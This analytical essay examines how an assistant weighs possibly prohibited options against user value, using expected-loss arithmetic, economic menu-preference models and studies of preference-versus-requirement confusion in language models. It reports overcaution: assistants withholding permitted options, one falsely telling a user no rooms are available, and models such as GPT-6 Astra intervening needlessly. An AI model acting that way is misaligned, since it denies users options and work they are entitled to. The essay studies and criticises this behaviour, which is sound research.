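Let *p* be the probability that the option is prohibited, *L* the cost of offering it if it is, and *V* the value the user loses if the assistant withholds it when it is permitted. Offering has an expected loss of *pL* and withholding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*V*, so the assistant should offer the option when

$$(1-p)\,V > p\,L .$$

A question with a reliable answer avoids both losses. It is worth asking when its cost *c* is below the smaller of the two:

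$$c < \min\{\,pL,\;(1-p)V\,\} .$$

An observer who initially thought a ban and a ten-minute dislike were equally likely would put *p* at about 0.57 after the 20 ordinary trips. Suppose accidents like these happen on 5 per cent of days. Over 250 trips, the tunnel would then save a net 15 minutes on each of 12.5 mornings, so *V* is 187.5 minutes. Withholding the tunnel all year therefore has an expected loss of about 80 minutes.

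Whether offering it is better depends on *L*. If she would correct the assistant after one bad suggestion, the harm happens only once, and offering is worthwhile if that harm is equivalent to less than about 139 minutes. If the harm would recur every time, the limit is about 11 minutes per suggestion.

An inflated *p* leads to the wrong decision even when the assistant follows the rule exactly. If an assistant used Stocking and colleagues' figure of about 7 in a billion for the chance that the tunnel is permitted, it would calculate the expected time lost by withholding the tunnel all year as less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

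The next table gives the expected loss, in minutes, from each of the four responses on a single morning with accidents. It assumes that a warning takes half a minute to read and leads her to discover a real ban 90 per cent of the time. It also assumes that a question takes a minute and that she answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a ban.

| Cost if the tunnel is banned (*L*) | Offer | Warn | Ask | Withhold |
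|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 minutes (she ignores the suggestion) | **0.3** | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 20 minutes (she turns back at the entrance) | 11.5 | **1.6** | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 60 minutes (a small fine) | 34.4 | 3.9 | **3.0** | 6.4 |
| 300 minutes (a large fine) | 172 | 17.7 | 7.4 | **6.4** |

In the last row, asking is worse than withholding because no answer would change what the assistant does. Even if she says she is allowed through, a 6.6 per cent chance of a ban remains, so offering the tunnel would have an expected loss of 20 minutes, compared with 14 for withholding it. The simple rule for questions therefore needs correcting when answers can be wrong, because a question is worth no more than the expected loss it removes. A height sign, which is more reliable than her memory, could still change the decision. An answer that stays valid all year is also worth more than the table shows,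 because the assistant needs to ask only once.

These figures assume that any dislike is worth exactly ten minutes. Under the wider set of explanations in the previous section, which included dislikes of 20 and 40 minutes, the probability of a ban was only 27 per cent. Yet the expected loss from withholding the tunnel on such a morning falls from 6.4 minutes to 4.3, because she gains only 5 minutes by using the tunnel if her dislike is worth 20, and will decline it if her dislike is worth 40. Withholding now loses her about 54 minutes over the year, and offering is worthwhile on a given morning if *L* is below about 16.

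### Offering an option and acting on it

The 16-minute limit holds only if the commuter can decline the tunnel. If an automated car takes it without asking, a commuter with a 40-minute dislike ends up 15 minutes worse off. Before counting any harm from a ban, the expected gain on that morning drops from 4.3 minutes to 0.3, and the largest acceptable *L* drops from 16 minutes to about one. An assistant can therefore be justified in suggesting the tunnel when it would not be justified in choosing it for her.

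Economists have studied the value of being able to choose later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who first choose a set of options and later pick one option from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may prefer the union of two sets to either one alone. The commuter has this preference if she doesn't yet know which mornings will have accidents. If a morning of type *s* has probability π_*s*, and road *x* is worth *u*_*s*(*x*) to her on such a morning, a menu *A* is worth

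$$U(A)=\sum_s \pi_s \max_{x\in A} u_s(x) .$$

Adding a road can't lower any of these maximums. The tunnel raises the maximum by 15 minutes on 5 per cent of mornings, so offering it gains her an average of 0.75 minutes a day, or the same 187.5 minutes over 250 trips. In this model, even offering a banned road does no harm, provided she knows about the ban and can ignore the suggestion.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain why someone might prefer a shorter menu. In their example, a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but by lunchtime she craves a hamburger. They give a menu the value

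$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y),$$

where *u* is the value she gives each meal in the morning and *v* measures how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, while the hamburger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 5. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. With both meals on the menu, she still chooses the vegetarian dish, because 10 + 0 exceeds 4 + 5, but the menu is worth only 5. The missing 5 units are the cost of self-control. If the hamburger's temptation rises to 8, she chooses it and the menu is worth 4.

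Adding the hamburger to the list harms this woman, even though she is allowed to eat it and free to decline it. *V* is then negative, so the assistant should leave the hamburger off even if it is certain that nothing prohibits it. Her orders may not reveal the temptation, because a woman who resists it orders the same lunch as one who never felt it. Her choice of a vegetarian restaurant, or a request to leave hamburgers off the list, is better evidence.

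*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) presents a model in which a person may want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others. There is less agreement on how much a longer list can hurt. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that if someone prefers menu *A* to menu *B*, the combined menu is no better than *A* and no worse than *B*. They acknowledge that this excludes cases where temptations build up as the list gets longer, which may make the combined menu worse than either part. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini challenged the assumption in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009). An assistant that can easily produce twenty suggestions should take seriously the possibility that temptations build up in this way.

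Under some other prohibitions, too, *L* includes more than the time it takes to decline an offer. A diner who has told the assistant about her nut allergy will assume that it has checked the list, so she may think a listed dish is safe even if it contains nuts. A person recovering from an addiction may have asked never to see certain products. In some cases the law forbids the offer itself, as when a shop may not promote alcohol to children.

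### Choosing which prohibitions to ask about

When several options might be off limits, asking about all of them would be tedious. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that may ask one question about a few of them. The agent sorts the things it could change into free, locked and unknown. It treats the unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise, so by default it withholds options that would change them.

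In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet, and the other paths require it to move a box or open a door. The robot doesn't know which of these changes the user would accept, so it first works out which permissions could affect its plan. It can ignore one of the boxes and one of the doors, because none of its best plans would involve moving that box or opening that door, whatever the user said.

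From the remaining features, the robot chooses a question *Q* of limited length. Let *F* be the set of features that are actually free, and *u*(*Q*, *F*) the value of the best plan the robot knows to be safe once it has the answer. The regret of *Q* is the most it could lose by not having asked a different question *Q*′ of the same length:

$$\text{MR}(Q)=\max_{Q',\,F}\;\big[u(Q',F)-u(Q,F)\big] .$$

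The assistant asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret. This criterion needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody can estimate them, but it can choose the less useful question when someone can. Suppose the assistant may ask about either the tunnel, which would save a net 15 minutes, or a private road, which would save 8. Asking about the tunnel risks missing 8 minutes, and asking about the private road risks missing 15, so the assistant asks about the tunnel. But if the tunnel has a 5 per cent chance of being open and the private road has a 50 per cent chance, asking about the tunnel saves an expected 0.75 minutes, while asking about the private road saves an expected 4.

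Zhang, Durfee and Singh ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search in less time. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. They also gave each feature a fixed probability of being free, and found that asking rarely helped when this probability was very low.

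The method assumes that the user's answers are correct and that each feature is either free or locked. A commuter who would accept the tunnel only to save more than ten minutes cannot answer accurately. If she says "locked", the assistant will never offer the tunnel, however much time it saves, and if she says "free", it will send her through the tunnel to save two minutes. The assistant would have to include the size of the saving in its question.

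The default also fails when every plan involves something unknown, since the agent then has no safe plan to start from. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (2020), by the same researchers, gives an algorithm for this case. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### Wrong assumptions about what the user could have chosen

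An assistant that is wrong about a ban may also misjudge the user's tastes, because it compares her choices with the wrong set of alternatives. Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of a shopper overlooking cheaper peanuts, sorted mistakes about the set of alternatives into five classes and measured how much worse a simulated robot performed under each.

The experiment used four grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from a limited set. The robot then inferred the person's reward twice, once with the correct set and once with a wrong one, and planned its own path each time. The loss is the reward the robot gave up by using the wrong set, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2.

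| Class | Options the robot assumed | Best option overall | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few | Available to the person | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too many | Available to the person | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some missing and some added | Available to the person | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too many | Unavailable to the person | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some missing and some added | Unavailable to the person | 2.06 |

B3, the worst class, is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers. This is why the robot can infer the opposite of what she wants. The largest loss in that class was nearly 25.

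On an ordinary morning, a false ban on the tunnel belongs to class A1. The commuter's best option is the main road, and the assistant wrongly thinks she had one fewer alternative. Missing a real ban belongs to class B2 if the tunnel would have been her first choice. The averages suggest that the false ban does less harm, but each class had only 24 cases and the losses varied widely.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is zero under certain symmetry conditions. The person must choose the same thing from either set, and the robot must be as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Losses from assuming too few options then cancel gains from assuming too many. An assistant that always infers bans only makes the mistake of assuming too few options, so it has no gains to cancel its losses.

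More importantly, the robot in these tests could take any path, including those it had inferred the person could not take. The experiment therefore measured how a false ban distorts the inferred reward, but not the harm done when an assistant also refuses to offer the option. For the commuter, this second harm accounts for all 80 minutes.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when unsure, since this makes class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. For the tunnel, that means assuming that the commuter could have used it and reading her avoidance as a dislike. This is a reasonable way to avoid inferring a false ban, but the assistant should still allow for a real one before sending her there. The advice would mislead the assistant about the man who never takes the train, because assuming that he could have boarded is the mistake that makes him seem to dislike trains.

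### Requirements and preferences in language-model assistants

Assistants built on language models usually learn what people avoid from conversation as well as from behaviour. Researchers have begun to test whether these models can tell a requirement from a preference. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes facts about a user that an assistant should ignore, those that should support its answer and those that must dominate it. When someone asks for a restaurant, a taste for spicy food should support the recommendation, while being vegetarian should dominate it.

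*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three roles to test language models that grade other assistants' answers. It has 403 invented conversation histories, each with one good answer and one that contains a deliberate error. Some histories state the user's wishes directly, while others show them only through a choice or a rejection. In one type of error, the answer treats a preference as a requirement. In another, it gives too little weight to something that should count.

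The four models with published results recognised between 10.6 and 42.6 per cent of the answers that gave a preference too much weight, compared with 63.6 to 93.2 per cent of those that gave a consideration too little. A developer who used such graders to improve an assistant would therefore catch answers that underweight a consideration more reliably than answers that treat a dislike as a prohibition. Part of the gap may arise because underweighting is often visible in the answer itself, as the graders recognised about 71 per cent of those answers even without the conversation history. The correct role is also sometimes debatable, since human annotators agreed with the benchmark on 86.3 per cent of the roles.

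*First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on more than 3,500 pairs of a screenshot and a request, taken from shopping, booking and map applications. Each request combines requirements with preferences. In one example, a user needed a room for two people at no more than $300 a night and preferred a rating of at least 8.5. Several rooms met both requirements, but the assistant replied that none were available because it had treated the preferred rating as a third requirement.

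When Ju and colleagues also gave the models correct labels for the requirements, the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an openly available model, rose from 34.5 to 77.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already much better at interpreting the requests, improved only from 81.8 to 84.3 per cent. They attribute the Qwen model's failures to treating every wish as mandatory. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model also scored only 29.6 per cent on requests that no option could satisfy, which a model that made this error should correctly refuse. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

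Training can help. Ju and colleagues rewarded models for sorting requirements correctly as well as for reaching the right answer. On held-out requests, a smaller Qwen model's overall score rose from 39.8 to 55.8 per cent. It rose by 26 points on requests where several options met the must-haves, but fell by nearly 2 points where none did.

An assistant could also ask users to label their own requirements, but the labels may be misleading. In *U-Define* (2026), people planning tasks with a language model sorted their wishes into hard and soft constraints. Five participants moved preferences into the hard group after the model's plan failed to satisfy them, to make the model prioritise them. An assistant that later took those labels literally would hide options the participants might have accepted. An assistant with memory can carry such mistakes into other conversations. In *OP-Bench* (2026),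 which measures the overuse of personal information, assistants with memory scored between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent lower than the same models without it.

A model that can sort requirements still has to judge when a question is worth asking. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment with 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. The model should act if one choice is acceptable whatever the missing information turns out to be. It should ask if the right choice depends on that information, and propose relaxing a constraint if no choice satisfies every constraint. For example, if a group would choose the same apartment regardless of how one member ranks two other apartments, the assistant has no reason to ask about that ranking.

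GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made the right decision 92.6 per cent of the time. Of its 321 failures, 303 came on problems where it should have just acted, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551. Both models therefore intervened needlessly much more often than they missed a necessary question or repair. The instructions caused part of this tendency. On a separate set of paired problems, telling Astra exactly what the answer should contain raised the share of pairs it decided correctly from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent. The prompts in these tests identified the constraints in advance, so the models never had to work out whether an avoidance was a constraint.
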